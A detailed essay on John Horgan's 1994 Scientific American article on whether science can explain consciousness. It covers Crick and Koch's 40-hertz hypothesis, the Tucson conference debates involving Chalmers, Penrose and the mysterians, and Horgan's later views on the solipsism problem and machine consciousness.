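# John Horgan's 1994 article "Can Science Explain Consciousness?"

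## The neuroscience of consciousness before the article, 1990 to early 1994

"Can Science Explain Consciousness?" is a seven-page article by the American journalist John Horgan in the July 1994 issue of *Scientific American* (volume 271, number 1, starting on page 88). Horgan (1994) asked whether experiments on the brain can explain consciousness, meaning subjective experience, or what it is like to see, feel or think something. He covered the work of the biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, doubts about whether such experiments could succeed, and scepticism about theories that trace consciousness to quantum effects. The occasion for the article was a conference in Tucson, Arizona, that April.

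Horgan was a staff writer at the magazine from 1986 until 1997, when it fired him in a dispute over his first book, *The End of Science*. He has degrees in English and journalism and no scientific training, as he concedes in his biography on the website for his later book *Mind-Body Problems*. By 1994 he had interviewed both Crick and Koch.

### A subject most neuroscientists avoided

Crick, who had co-discovered DNA's double helix, had moved to brain research at the Salk Institute in California. Koch worked at the California Institute of Technology. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) began by complaining that most work in cognitive science and neuroscience made no reference to consciousness, though many people thought it the main puzzle in explaining the mind in terms of neurons. They blamed the legacy of behaviourism, the school of psychology that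 admitted only observable behaviour as evidence, and also thought that most researchers could not see a useful way to study consciousness. The neurophysiologist Wolf Singer similarly recalls, in *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness*, that a few decades ago the search looked technically intractable and philosophically questionable, because it sought a material basis for something accessible only from the first-person perspective.

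A few books on consciousness had appeared in the late 1980s, but most described what the mind does and had little about neurons. Crick and Koch doubted that this could ever be enough, because many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Varying the inputs to a very complex system and watching its outputs would therefore not show which mechanism was inside.

They did not define consciousness, because they thought a premature definition would mislead, and they put off the question of what consciousness is for. They also set aside self-consciousness, which they treated as a special case, and qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. They assumed that higher mammals share some of the essential features of consciousness, which made animal experiments relevant. They also assumed, tentatively, that pain, sight and every other form of consciousness depend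 on one basic mechanism or a few. This last assumption matters because an explanation of vision might not explain pain if the two work differently.

The remaining question, which was one for experiments, was how the brain activity that goes with consciousness at any moment differs from the activity that does not. Activity that reliably goes with a particular conscious state is called a neural correlate of consciousness. Tononi and Koch (2008) later defined the term more strictly as the minimal neuronal mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for one specific conscious percept. The definition includes "minimal" because a whole functioning brain is sufficient for seeing red, and the aim is to find the smallest part of its activity that would still be sufficient. Crick and Koch wanted to know where the relevant neurons are, whether they belong to a particular type, and what, if anything, is special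 about their connections and firing.

Some clues came from patients with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the visual cortex. These patients can point fairly accurately at objects in a part of their visual field where they deny seeing anything. Some visual pathways must therefore guide the hand without producing awareness, and Crick and Koch said it was urgent to find out which ones.

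They chose to start with vision for practical reasons. Humans and the higher primates have similar visual systems, which is not true of language, and researchers already knew a lot about vision. Even if they had found the neural correlate of consciousness, they would not have explained why it comes with any experience at all, a question the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem.

### One picture, two percepts

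Crick liked to argue for this approach with a well-known drawing that viewers see alternately as a vase and as two faces in profile. Horgan (2024), in *Francis Crick's Depressing Hypothesis*, describes Crick handing him the drawing in 1991 and asking what he saw.

The light reaching the eye stays the same when the viewer's perception switches between the vase and the faces. Neurons that respond only to the lines on the paper keep firing as before, so they are poor candidates for the neural correlate. If some group of neurons changes its firing with each switch, that group is a candidate. An ordinary experiment does not allow this inference, because when an experimenter shows someone a vase and then takes it away, the input and the experience change together, and nobody can tell which of the two a given neuron's firing depends on.

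Crick and Koch described an experiment in which John Allman and his colleagues projected a small horizontal grating into one eye of a macaque and a vertical one into the other. People shown gratings this way see first one and then the other, switching every second or so. Monkeys that pressed one of two keys to signal a switch gave fairly similar results. Most neurons in the first visual area of the cortex kept responding to the constant input, while the firing of others tended to change with what the monkey apparently saw.

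The programme needed this kind of result, but it is ambiguous. A change in firing that accompanies the percept might reflect the percept itself, a shift of attention, or preparation for the key press, and rivalry alone does not distinguish between them.

### The binding problem and the 40-hertz hypothesis

Finding neurons that follow the percept would not have explained how they work together to let people see whole objects. The macaque cortex has perhaps two dozen distinct visual areas, which specialise in different features. Neurons in the area called MT respond mostly to motion and depth, and those in V4 respond mostly to colour and shape. Nobody had found a single area whose neurons correspond to everything an animal sees.

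The binding problem is how features that the brain processes in separate places come to be perceived as one object. When a red ball rolls left while a green ball rolls right, for example, neurons for red, green, leftward motion and rightward motion all fire at once, and this alone doesn't determine which colour goes with which direction. Crick and Koch rejected one conceivable answer, that every object has a dedicated neuron, which neuroscientists jokingly call a "grandmother cell", because there are far too many possible combinations of shape, colour, depth, motion and position.

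Crick and Koch's own answer was that neurons responding to the same object might fire in step, about 40 times a second. The neurons for "red" and "left" would fire at the same moments in each cycle, and that coincidence would mark the two features as belonging together. The figure of 40 was approximate, since the measured rhythms ranged from 35 to 75 hertz. Crick and Koch guessed that a person takes between 50 and 250 milliseconds to become conscious of something simple, which at 40 hertz is enough time for two to ten cycles of 25 milliseconds each.

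In their sketch, objects in view first set off responses in the various visual areas. An attentional mechanism then selects one location, probably the most conspicuous, through a competition with a single winner. Feedback, perhaps by way of the thalamus, makes the neurons that respond to that location fire in synchrony. Spikes that reach a neuron together affect it more than the same number spread over time, so the synchronised group has more influence on the rest of the brain. The bound object then enters working memory, which holds a few items for a few seconds, and the viewer is aware of the object.

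On this account the rhythm only joins up information about the ball that is already there. Crick and Koch wrote that no experimental evidence supported the idea that the oscillations themselves switch on working memory. They also wrote that others had proposed most of the theory's elements before them, notably Christoph von der Malsburg, who had argued that binding consists in correlated firing. They called the whole proposal a programme for research. They added in a parenthesis that they saw no reason why this unity should need "fancy quantum effects", a remark that bears on the disputes Horgan reported four years later.

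### The evidence from cats

The idea had some support from recordings that Singer, Charles Gray and their colleagues had made in the visual cortex of cats. In the experiment that Crick and Koch found most telling, the researchers recorded from two neurons about 7 millimetres apart. When a single bar of light moved across the cat's field of view, both neurons fired rhythmically at about 50 hertz, and their rhythms matched closely. When two shorter, separate bars moved instead, the match was weaker. Each neuron was responding to a moving bar in both cases, so the synchrony seemed to depend on whether they were responding to one object or two.

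Gray, Engel and colleagues (1990), in *Stimulus-Dependent Neuronal Oscillations in Cat Visual Cortex*, investigated which cells fire rhythmically and when. They used the autocorrelation function, which measures how often a neuron fires again after each possible delay; a neuron with a 50-hertz rhythm produces peaks at 20 milliseconds, 40 milliseconds and so on. They found rhythmic responses in 56% of standard complex cells (cells that respond to an edge of the right orientation anywhere within a small region) but in only 12% of simple cells, which need the edge in a more precise position. Longer bars strengthened the rhythm in all 11 cells tested. In 6 of those 11, a small moving spot of light evoked no rhythm. Moving stimuli evoked the rhythm much more effectively than stationary ones in 19 of 20 cells.

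The rhythm grows with the length of the bar, which fits the hypothesis because it looks like a sign of grouping. But people easily see small spots and stationary objects, so a theory that ties visual awareness to the rhythm has to explain why these evoke so little of it, at least in this part of the cortex.

The larger difficulty was that the cats were under light anaesthesia, and nobody knew what, if anything, they were aware of. If they were unconscious, then the rhythm occurs without awareness and so cannot be enough to produce it. If they were dimly conscious, the recordings are compatible with the theory but do little to support it. Stronger support would require comparing the response to a stimulus when the animal sees it with the response when it does not, and an anaesthetised cat gives no sign of which is which. The experiments were therefore much more relevant to binding than to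 consciousness. Crick and Koch acknowledged that the cats' state of awareness was unknown, but replied that researchers had seen similar oscillations in alert cats. They also cited a claim from work on people that a 40-hertz wave in the brain's response to clicks disappears when an anaesthetic removes consciousness.

### Crick's doubts and *The Astonishing Hypothesis*

Crick himself told Horgan about the weakness when Horgan visited him at the Salk Institute in November 1991 for a profile that *Scientific American* ran the following February. By Horgan's account, Crick volunteered that the best evidence for the oscillations came from unconscious cats. Crick called the theory "a good, brave, first attempt" but doubted that it would turn out to be right. He did not expect a solution soon. He compared exploratory research to working in a fog, and recalled that he and James Watson had made many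 false starts before the double helix.

Crick was much surer of the method. He said geneticists had known about genes and what genes did, but had to find the molecules to settle the matter, and he expected the same to be true of the mind. He was also sure of the general picture. He told Horgan that a person is aware of deciding to pick up a pen but not of the computation that produces the decision, which is why the decision seems free.

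On the way out, Crick showed Horgan the first paragraph of his draft of *The Astonishing Hypothesis*. The book came out in 1994, the same year as Horgan's article, with the subtitle *The Scientific Search for the Soul*. Crick claims in it that a person's joys, sorrows, memories, ambitions, sense of identity and free will are no more than the behaviour of a vast assembly of nerve cells and the molecules that go with them. He adapted a phrase from Lewis Carroll to sum this up, "You're nothing but a pack of neurons."

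This claim is far broader than the 40-hertz hypothesis and does not depend on it, since some other neural activity could be all there is to a mind even if the oscillations turned out to be irrelevant. Crick's editor did not find the claim all that astonishing, and when Crick asked Horgan's opinion of the title, Horgan agreed with her. He thought the claim was old-fashioned materialism and that "The Depressing Hypothesis" would be a more apt title. In *The Future of Mind-Science*, Horgan grouped Crick's sentence with other "nothing but" statements, such as the claim that we are nothing but a pack of sexual neuroses, and judged them all "defensible" but "inadequate".

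### What became of the 40-hertz hypothesis

Crick's doubts about the oscillations proved sound, although the oscillations are real. Gray and Viana Di Prisco (1997), in *Stimulus-Dependent Neuronal Oscillations and Local Synchronization in Striate Cortex*, addressed the worry about anaesthesia. They trained three cats to hold their gaze on a spot for up to three seconds and compared recordings from these alert cats with those from 11 anaesthetised ones. Significant oscillations appeared in 38 of 144 recordings from the alert cats (26%) and in 25 of 148 from the anaesthetised cats (17%). The average frequencies were 41.4 and 39.7 hertz, a difference well within the scatter. One alert cat supplied 32 of the 38 positive recordings, so the gap between 26% and 17% may mostly reflect differences between individual animals.

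So the rhythm is not an artefact of anaesthesia. But the same numbers are also evidence against using it as a mark of awareness, because it looks so similar in an alert cat and in one breathing halothane. Other experiments found that this kind of activity, called gamma, is often stronger under anaesthesia than without it.

In a talk in the later 1990s titled *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, Chalmers observed that the 40-hertz proposal had "faded away a little" and listed it among many rivals in what he called a "neural correlate zoo". In "A Framework for Consciousness" (2003), Crick and Koch, who had made the proposal, described the cortex as a place where coalitions of neurons form and compete, with the winner embodying what a person is conscious of at that moment. Synchronised firing was now only one of several things that might distinguish the winner, along with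 a sustained high rate of firing, firing in bursts, or special types of neuron. They no longer thought synchrony, at 40 hertz or otherwise, was sufficient for consciousness, but suggested that it might help a coalition to win and might not be needed afterwards.

Singer has defended a version of the idea, proposing that only widespread synchrony across the brain accompanies consciousness. That would account for the anaesthetised cats in the 1997 study, whose rhythms were local. A reply to him, *Is gamma band synchrony sufficient and necessary for consciousness?*, lists studies that found increased gamma synchrony in mental rotation, deductive reasoning, self-paced movement and memory storage, and describes it as a generic process that contributes to most higher mental functions. These studies show that gamma is not specific to consciousness, but not that it occurs without consciousness, since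 people who rotate shapes in their heads are presumably awake and aware.

Researchers also haven't settled what the gamma rhythm does in vision, where it first attracted Crick and Koch. Foster and Bartoli (2022), in *Aligning evidence for the genesis of visual gamma oscillations*, describe it as highly robust across species but say its function is still debated. They discuss an experiment in which small discontinuities in an image greatly reduced the gamma response. An image with a small break is still easy to see, so a strong gamma rhythm can hardly be necessary for seeing it.

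Koch did not defend the hypothesis for long. According to Horgan's *The Neuroscientist*, a chapter of a 2018 book, Koch kept pointing out weaknesses in every neural theory of consciousness, including his own, in the years after 1994. More than two decades after the paper with Crick, he was still looking for neural correlates, but of a different sort. In the review *Neural correlates of consciousness* (Koch 2016), he and three co-authors placed them mainly in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex rather than in the frontal and parietal network that handles monitoring and reporting. They dismissed some earlier candidate markers as illusory and favoured measures of how differentiated and how integrated the brain's activity is. These measures are close in spirit to integrated information theory, which Koch had by then adopted.

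## The Tucson conference and the July 1994 article

In April 1994 Koch presented the neural approach to an audience that included many who thought it could not succeed. The conference, "Toward a Scientific Basis for Consciousness", ran from 12 to 17 April at the University of Arizona's medical centre in Tucson. Its chief organiser, Stuart Hameroff, was an anaesthesiologist at the university who believed that consciousness depends on quantum effects. He later told the Tucson Weekly that scientists at earlier meetings had avoided the subject, partly because they did not want to be associated with the new-age speakers who discussed it.

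Horgan reported on the meeting in the July article and returned to it in a chapter of his 1999 book *The Undiscovered Mind*. He published an abridged version of that chapter in *Flashback* (Horgan, 2016) and told the story again in 2018. A library catalogue's abstract of the July article names only Crick and Koch. The quotations from Koch and the other speakers come from the later accounts, which appeared 5 to 24 years after the meeting and do not always agree on the wording.

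### A mixed programme

*Tucson Conference Information* (Wilken, 1994), sent to an email forum three weeks before the conference, lists the programme's 46 talks. Three were listed under "neurobiology of consciousness", and 12 were in sessions on quantum theory or on "sub-neural mechanisms", meaning processes inside cells. Other speakers discussed blindsight, split brains, Alzheimer's disease and meditation.

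Horgan remembers the stranger contributions best. Andrew Weil, an advocate of alternative medicine, said that he and a friend had shared the same hallucinations after smoking dried toad venom. Danah Zohar said that human thoughts are quantum fluctuations of the vacuum energy of the universe, which "is really God". In the halls, a man in white pyjamas told Horgan that plants and rocks are conscious too, and Horgan replied that scientists would not get far with such a flexible definition. Even the talks with data and equations seemed slightly odd to him.

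Steve Potter, a biologist from Koch's institution, came away with a better impression. In *Toward a Scientific Basis for Consciousness*, a review he wrote within a week of the meeting, Potter (1994) put the attendance at about 300 and judged all but a couple of the talks "non-flaky". He and Horgan differed partly because Potter accepted any talk that led to testable hypotheses, including some of the speculation about cell structures that Horgan dismissed.

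Potter thought that Bruce McNaughton had presented the best data. McNaughton recorded from up to 150 neurons at once in the hippocampus of a rat as it foraged in a box. Some cells fired only when the rat was in a particular place, and he could predict the rat's path from their firing. Cells that started to fire together during the foraging also fired together in the nap afterwards, so the rat may have been dreaming about the box. The work was a success for the study of neurons, but it left open whether foraging or napping feels like anything to a rat. Horgan does not mention it in *Flashback*.

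### Koch's lecture

Koch spoke on Thursday morning, and his talk had the same title as his 1990 paper with Crick. According to Horgan, he defined consciousness as the ability to pay attention to one subset of the stimuli that constantly reach the mind. He showed the drawing of the vase and the two faces, suggested that 40-hertz oscillations might underlie the shifts of attention between them, and admitted that the evidence was tenuous. He said that once researchers understood visual consciousness, they might move on to self-consciousness and even free will.

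He argued that nobody could ever confirm whether bacteria, computers or the whole cosmos are conscious, so scientists should save such questions for "late-night conversations over beer". He thought researchers should instead study brains, the only matter that we know to be conscious.

Koch also conceded that science might never settle the mind-body problem, the question of how matter gives rise to mind, to everyone's satisfaction. He quoted Clint Eastwood's Dirty Harry on a man's need to know his limitations, and the audience laughed and clapped. The concession narrows his disagreement with the critics, because he was arguing that science could find neural correlates and left open whether finding them would answer every question about the mind.

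### The hard problem

David Chalmers, a little-known Australian philosopher in his late twenties, then at Washington University in St. Louis, had spoken the morning before. He argued that theories of the brain can explain functions such as attention, memory and introspection, but not why experience accompanies these functions. He called this the hard problem. Explaining the functions was "easy" only by comparison, in that researchers know what an explanation would look like.

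To explain a function, a scientist finds a mechanism and shows that it performs the function. If synchronised neurons select one object from a cluttered scene, the synchrony fully explains the selection. It does not seem to explain experience, because we can still ask why the selecting feels like anything. We can imagine an android that picks out the same object, remembers it and talks about it with no experience at all. If such an android is a coherent possibility, a full description of the functions does not settle whether experience is present. Koch's definition of consciousness as a kind of attention is open to this objection.

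Chalmers traces his interest in the question to childhood. In *How Dave Chalmers Invented the "Hard Problem"*, Horgan (2015) reports that Chalmers got glasses at ten and found that the world suddenly looked deeper. He more or less understood how the brain combines the images from two eyes and why this would help him catch a ball, but not why it should make the world look so vivid. Chalmers does not claim to have discovered the problem, since the philosopher Thomas Nagel had raised it in a 1974 essay that asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat.

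In his best reply, Koch compared the hard problem to vitalism, the old belief that living things need a special force beyond chemistry. In a passage from *Nature* that Horgan quotes, Koch suggested that the hard problem might disappear as vitalism had, once scientists knew every step from light on the retina to the neurons associated with a feeling of redness. If it did not, people might have to accept that subjective feeling arises from the physical world in a way science cannot analyse further.

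The comparison with vitalism is a fair warning against declaring a problem insoluble too early, but the two cases differ. Vitalists doubted that chemistry could produce functions such as growth and reproduction, and biologists refuted them by showing how it does. Chalmers already grants that neurons can carry out all the functions of a conscious person, so more discoveries of that kind would not refute his argument. A critic has to deny that anything remains to be explained once those functions are explained.

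### Information and the thermostat

Chalmers left open the possibility that consciousness can be explained. He suggested that a theory of consciousness might take information as fundamental, just as physicists take space, time, mass and energy as fundamental and do not explain them in terms of anything else. Information always has some physical form, such as ink on paper or electrons in a computer, and Chalmers proposed that it also has an experiential aspect.

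His example was a thermostat. In a simple one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. The switch is either open or closed, so it carries one bit of information. The physical aspect of that bit is the position of the switch. Its experiential aspect, if there is one, could have no more structure than the bit itself, so it would be only a difference between two states, without colour, thought or any sense of self. A person's brain has vastly more states, related in complicated ways, and the person's experience is correspondingly rich. A mouse is between the two in both respects.

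In Tucson, Chalmers suggested only that a thermostat might have experience. According to Horgan, Chalmers accepted the idea in later writings. The idea is attractive because one principle covers every case, with no arbitrary level of complexity at which consciousness suddenly appears. The drawback is that it makes almost everything conscious, a view philosophers call panpsychism. Horgan had already heard a version of this view from the man in pyjamas.

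Koch objected that nobody could test the idea. If one researcher thinks the thermostat has a tiny experience and another thinks it has none, both still expect it to switch the heating on at the same temperature, and no measurement will show which of them is right. Chalmers has conceded much of this. He told Horgan in 2015 that a "consciousness meter" he could point at a person, a dog or a flower would be a huge advance, but that no such device exists. His proposal does make predictions about people, who can report their experiences. For example, if two shades look similar to someone, the brain states that carry them should also be similar. But Koch could accept that prediction without accepting that thermostats have experiences.

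Horgan raised his own objection in his 2018 account, and there is no sign that he made it in 1994. He calls theories of this kind circular because information means nothing without a mind to be informed, so they explain consciousness by something that presupposes it. This is true of information in the everyday sense. But in the mathematical theory that engineers developed in the 1940s to measure the capacity of telephone lines, information depends on how many alternatives a signal distinguishes, and the thermostat's switch distinguishes two whether or not anybody looks at it. Chalmers can therefore avoid the circularity by using the mathematical sense, but he must then explain why information in that minimal sense should have an experiential aspect at all. The only reason he offered was the simplicity of the principle.

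### The exchange at the reception

Koch raised the matter with Chalmers at a cocktail reception, asking why he didn't just say that "the Holy Ghost comes down and makes you conscious." In Horgan's 2018 account, Chalmers answered drily that this hypothesis was unnecessarily complicated and did not match his subjective experience. Koch asked how he could know that Chalmers's experience was the same as his, and added, "How do I even know you're conscious?"

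Horgan was delighted by the exchange and wrote it down for his article. Koch's question was a good one for someone who had just speculated about thermostats, but it also raises a problem for Koch. Researchers looking for neural correlates have to know when a subject is conscious of something, and they know only because the subject says so or presses a key. A scientist who seriously doubted that Chalmers was conscious could not use him in an experiment. Koch dealt with this by focusing on people and animals with similar brains, whose consciousness nobody really doubts. Horgan later developed the question into his own argument, which he called the solipsism problem.

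### Penrose, Gödel and microtubules

The Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose drew as much excitement as Chalmers. He thought that neuroscience could not even account for what mathematicians do. His argument, which he had made in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply to produce theorems. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. Because F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

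Penrose's argument then goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that mathematicians reason by following some algorithm, so that a system F can prove everything they can establish.
2. Mathematicians trust their own reasoning, so they must accept that F is consistent.
3. They can follow Gödel's proof, so they can see that G is true.
4. F cannot prove G.
5. Mathematicians can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition.

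The standard objection is to the second step. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent, not just believe it. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms on which he tried to found arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. And if our reasoning does follow an algorithm, it is probably too complicated for us to recognise as ours, let alone check for consistency. Penrose replies that mathematicians' errors are correctable, and that he means what they could establish in principle. But a machine could correct its errors as well, and nobody has shown that the corrected version of human reasoning is consistent.

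Penrose also appealed to his own experience, telling the audience that his mathematical ideas came from sudden insights into a beautiful Platonic realm rather than from a step-by-step process. This is weak evidence, since people are unaware of most of what their brains do. Crick had made that point to Horgan in 1991 about the decision to pick up a pen.

Ordinary quantum mechanics did not meet Penrose's needs, because a computer can calculate its predictions, however slowly, so he called for "a new physical theory". He suggested that the relevant effects might occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes in a cell's internal skeleton. Hameroff, who had already proposed microtubules as the seat of consciousness, was delighted. Potter describes the idea behind several of the talks: each protein unit in a microtubule can switch between two shapes, depending on the shapes of its neighbours, and in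 simulations waves of switching travelled along the tube as if it were processing information. Hameroff pointed out that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, behaves in quite complex ways without a nervous system, and proposed that its microtubules control this behaviour.

Hameroff and Penrose (1996) combined the two ideas in a paper for the conference proceedings. A quantum system can be in a mixture of several states until it "collapses" into one of them. They proposed that this collapse happens spontaneously in microtubules, through a physical process Penrose had postulated, and that it is essential for consciousness.

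Critics in Tucson replied that physicists generally see these quantum effects only at temperatures far below that of a living brain. John Taylor, a physicist at King's College London who also spoke at the meeting, argued in India Environment Portal's *The essence of being* (1995) that thermal noise in a warm brain would drown out any quantum event that carried information. Supporters could answer that microtubules might protect the effects through special properties, such as ordering the water inside them. Potter called the microtubule theories "rampant speculation" but agreed that they made testable predictions. He also noted that practically all cells contain microtubules, so the theory has to explain why a brain is conscious and a liver apparently is not.

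Koch said the whole case rested on a bad syllogism: quantum mechanics is mysterious, consciousness is mysterious, so they must be related. Potter credits Chalmers with a very similar joke in the closing discussion. Chalmers had good reason to make it, because his argument applies to quantum processes as much as to neurons. Even if a quantum collapse in a microtubule gave Penrose his mathematical insight, we could still ask why it felt like anything.

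### McGinn and the mysterians

The philosopher Colin McGinn, who was not a scheduled speaker, held the most pessimistic view in the debate at the time. In *The Problem of Consciousness* (1991) he argued that human brains, like those of other animals, evolved with limited abilities. Just as a rat cannot understand quantum mechanics, humans may be unable to understand how matter produces mind. McGinn thought that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that we cannot form a concept of it. In his view, looking inward shows us only experiences and examining a brain shows us only neurons, so neither method shows how the two are linked.

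The philosopher Owen Flanagan, who gave the opening talk in Tucson, had named such sceptics the "new mysterians", after the 1960s rock group Question Mark and the Mysterians.

One reply to McGinn is that the rat is a poor comparison, because rats do not wonder about quantum mechanics. Humans can at least state the mind-body problem, and they have come to understand many things that were no use to their ancestors, including quantum mechanics. This does not refute McGinn, since a creature might be able to ask a question but not grasp the answer. But he had little evidence that humans are in that position. By 1994 only a few neuroscientists had been working on consciousness, and only for a few years, so their failure to explain it was to be expected even if the problem was merely difficult. Koch later gave Horgan a practical objection, that people who believe a problem is insoluble stop trying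 to solve it.

### Where Horgan stood in 1994

The catalogue abstract of the July article lists "cynicism" about using experiments to understand consciousness, but that is the cataloguer's word and may refer to the people Horgan interviewed. Horgan's 2016 blog post, *The Mind–Body Problem, Scientific Regress and "Woo"*, is a better guide to his own view. In it, he recalled that his article had implied that Koch was defending common sense against "woo", or flaky ideas. Horgan liked Chalmers's account of how hard the problem is but not the information proposal, and the search for neural correlates had seemed promising to him.

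The one phrase Horgan has quoted from the article fits this picture. He admits in *Dispatch from the Desert of Consciousness Research, Part 1* that he called Hameroff an "aging hipster". But he wrote both recollections 22 years later, after Koch had adopted integrated information theory. By then Horgan was arguing that the field had gone backwards, and a memory of Koch as level-headed in 1994 suited that argument.

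Horgan was probably not yet a mysterian. He wrote in 2016 that the position seemed "increasingly reasonable" to him, which suggests that he came to accept it gradually. But he was already thinking about the limits of science. In a telephone call in December 1992, Koch had told him about a character in a Thomas Mann novel who names the creation of matter, of life and of consciousness as three great mysteries. Horgan says the conversation helped inspire *The End of Science*.

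### Chalmers's reply to both camps

In December 1995 Chalmers published *The Puzzle of Conscious Experience* in *Scientific American*. He opposed both the reductionists, who expect neuroscience and psychology to explain consciousness in the usual way, and the mysterians, who expect no explanation at all. He used the hard problem to argue against the reductionists. Against the mysterians, he argued that a new kind of theory might succeed, probably one with new fundamental laws in which information could play a central part. He called these ideas "faint glimmerings" and said the details were still out of reach.

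He notes on his website that the magazine edited the article heavily, and he recommends a longer paper instead. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) begins with the observation that we know nothing more intimately than conscious experience, yet nothing is harder to explain. The paper drew 26 commentaries, including one by Crick and Koch and one by Hameroff and Penrose. Chalmers answered them together in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*.

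Chalmers's answer to the reductionists is the stronger of the two. A fundamental law would specify which experiences go with which physical states, but it would not explain why there is any experience in the first place, the question that made the problem hard. Koch had similarly said that people might have to accept the link between brain and feeling as a fact about the world. But Chalmers wanted a general law that would apply to mice and thermostats as well as people, and he did not have one. When Horgan asked him about it again in 2015, Chalmers said he would be happy to have some serious candidate theories in 50 or 100 years, and that whether anyone would fully succeed was "an open question".

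## From explaining the mind to building one, 1996 to 2022

In *The End of Science* (1996), Horgan made consciousness part of a much broader argument that physics, cosmology and evolutionary biology had already made their deepest discoveries, and that science would probably never explain the origin of the universe, of life or of consciousness. He thought the mysterians might well be right about consciousness. A hostile review by the World Socialist Web Site (1999) accused him of treating every current problem as proof that science had reached an end. The complaint has some force when applied to consciousness, because a young field would also have many unsolved problems.

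He was more exact in *A Talk by John Horgan*, a defence of the book. He predicted that neuroscientists would match brain processes to memory, perception and other functions in ever finer detail, and that doctors would diagnose and treat mental illness better as a result. But he thought the mind-body problem, free will and the "solipsism paradox" would remain unsolved. So he expected Crick and Koch's programme to go well and still leave people dissatisfied.

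Some critics replied that research on the mind had more revolutionary potential than any other science and deserved a fuller treatment. In *The Undiscovered Mind*, an article summarising his 1999 book of the same name, Horgan says he wrote the book in response. The book covered psychiatry, behavioural genetics and artificial intelligence as well as neuroscience, and he found little progress in explaining the mind, treating its disorders or replicating its abilities. This brought artificial intelligence into his argument as one of several fields that had promised too much.

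The first chapter of *The Undiscovered Mind* describes neuroscience as a kind of "anti-progress". Gerald Fischbach, who headed Harvard's neuroscience department, told Horgan that researchers had once thought the neurotransmitter acetylcholine had a single receptor and now knew of at least ten. Nobody could fit such findings together. Horgan called this the Humpty Dumpty dilemma, his broader name for the binding problem. He thought it affected artificial intelligence too, since engineers also divide the mind into modules.

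Horgan felt the difficulty most keenly in Patricia Goldman-Rakic's laboratory at Yale. She had trained monkeys to remember for a few seconds where a light had flashed, and had found neurons that kept firing after the light went out. She considered this the physiology of cognition. Horgan confessed that he could not see how her graphs explained memory or free will. She replied, "I think it's in your head," when he said that philosophers called this the explanatory gap.

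She had a point. Joseph Levine, who coined the term "explanatory gap" in 1983, was mainly concerned with felt experience, but Horgan stretched it to cover memory, reasoning and behaviour. Neurons that hold a location for a few seconds partly explain how a monkey remembers it, but not why remembering feels like anything. Horgan treated these two questions as a single mystery of the mind, and this later affected what he wrote about machines.

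### The solipsism problem

Koch's question about how he could know that Chalmers was conscious became an argument in the book's chapter on consciousness. Horgan granted there that studies of anaesthesia and blindsight might isolate the neural events that are necessary and sufficient for consciousness in humans. What nobody could find, he thought, were the conditions that are necessary and sufficient in any collection of matter. His reasoning comes to this:

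1. Each of us can observe only our own experience.
2. Whatever we observe about another being, including its speech, behaviour and internal workings, is logically compatible with its having no experience.
3. To confirm a general theory of consciousness, researchers would have to check it against cases in which they already knew whether experience was present.
4. They never know this about anything except themselves.
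5. So no experiment can confirm such a theory or settle whether a particular machine is conscious.

In 1999, Horgan wrote that if computers learned to chat with us "like old friends", many people would be inclined to think they were conscious. Reasonable people could always disagree, he added, because no test would settle the question.

The fourth step is the weak one. If "know" means being certain, the step is true, but it applies to other people as much as to computers. Researchers then could not find the neural conditions for human consciousness either, though Horgan had just said they might. He needs a standard by which we can know that other people are conscious but cannot know whether machines are, and he does not supply one.

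By any ordinary standard, we have plenty of evidence about what other people feel. A friend with toothache has a brain like ours, built by the same evolutionary process. She winces as we do, and the injection that stops our pain also stops her complaints. The simplest explanation by far is that her tooth hurts. Horgan relied on such a standard when critics objected that he could not prove science was ending. He answered that lack of certainty did not prevent "cogent arguments in favor of one scenario over another".

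An observation counts as evidence of consciousness if it is more likely when a being is conscious than when it is not. The friend's behaviour easily meets this test. A computer's friendly talk is weaker evidence, because engineers might build a machine to talk that way whether or not it felt anything. A weaker version of Horgan's remark about computers therefore still holds. The evidence gets weaker the less something resembles us, and for a talking machine it may be too weak to settle the question.

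### Explanation and revelation

Horgan also thought that people arguing about consciousness meant different things by "explain". Koch wanted a neural model, while Chalmers and Penrose wanted what Horgan called a revelation, a theory that would make the mystery vanish "like the sun burning off a morning fog".

The distinction clears up much of the quarrel in Tucson, but it also makes Horgan's pessimism hard to refute. If a theory fails whenever somebody still feels puzzled, every theory will fail. A feeling of revelation is also a poor test of whether a theory succeeds. In an episode from the book's final chapter, Horgan tried on goggles and headphones that produced pulsing lights and tones one evening during the 1994 conference, and felt that he was about to grasp the key to everything.

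Horgan changed his mind more than once about whether science would explain consciousness. In *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem* (2008), he wrote that he had been a "hard-core mysterian" a decade earlier because he could not imagine what a solution would look like. He now thought it would be a neural code, the rules by which patterns of firing carry perceptions, memories and thoughts. Researchers could now implant arrays of electrodes that exchanged signals with thousands of neurons, and he was "cautiously optimistic" that they would crack the code within a few decades.

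He still did not expect a revelation. He compared the code to quantum mechanics, which physicists accept because it works, even though it puzzles them. The comparison fits because a neural code would be something like a dictionary that translates firing patterns into experiences, and Chalmers could ask why the pattern in each entry comes with any experience at all.

### The neural code against the singularity

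The same year, Horgan used the neural code to argue against the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. In some versions, people upload their minds into computers and live there for ever. His article, *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), appeared in a special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine where he had once worked. He wrote that he was 54, had a trick knee, and would have loved to believe in the singularity.

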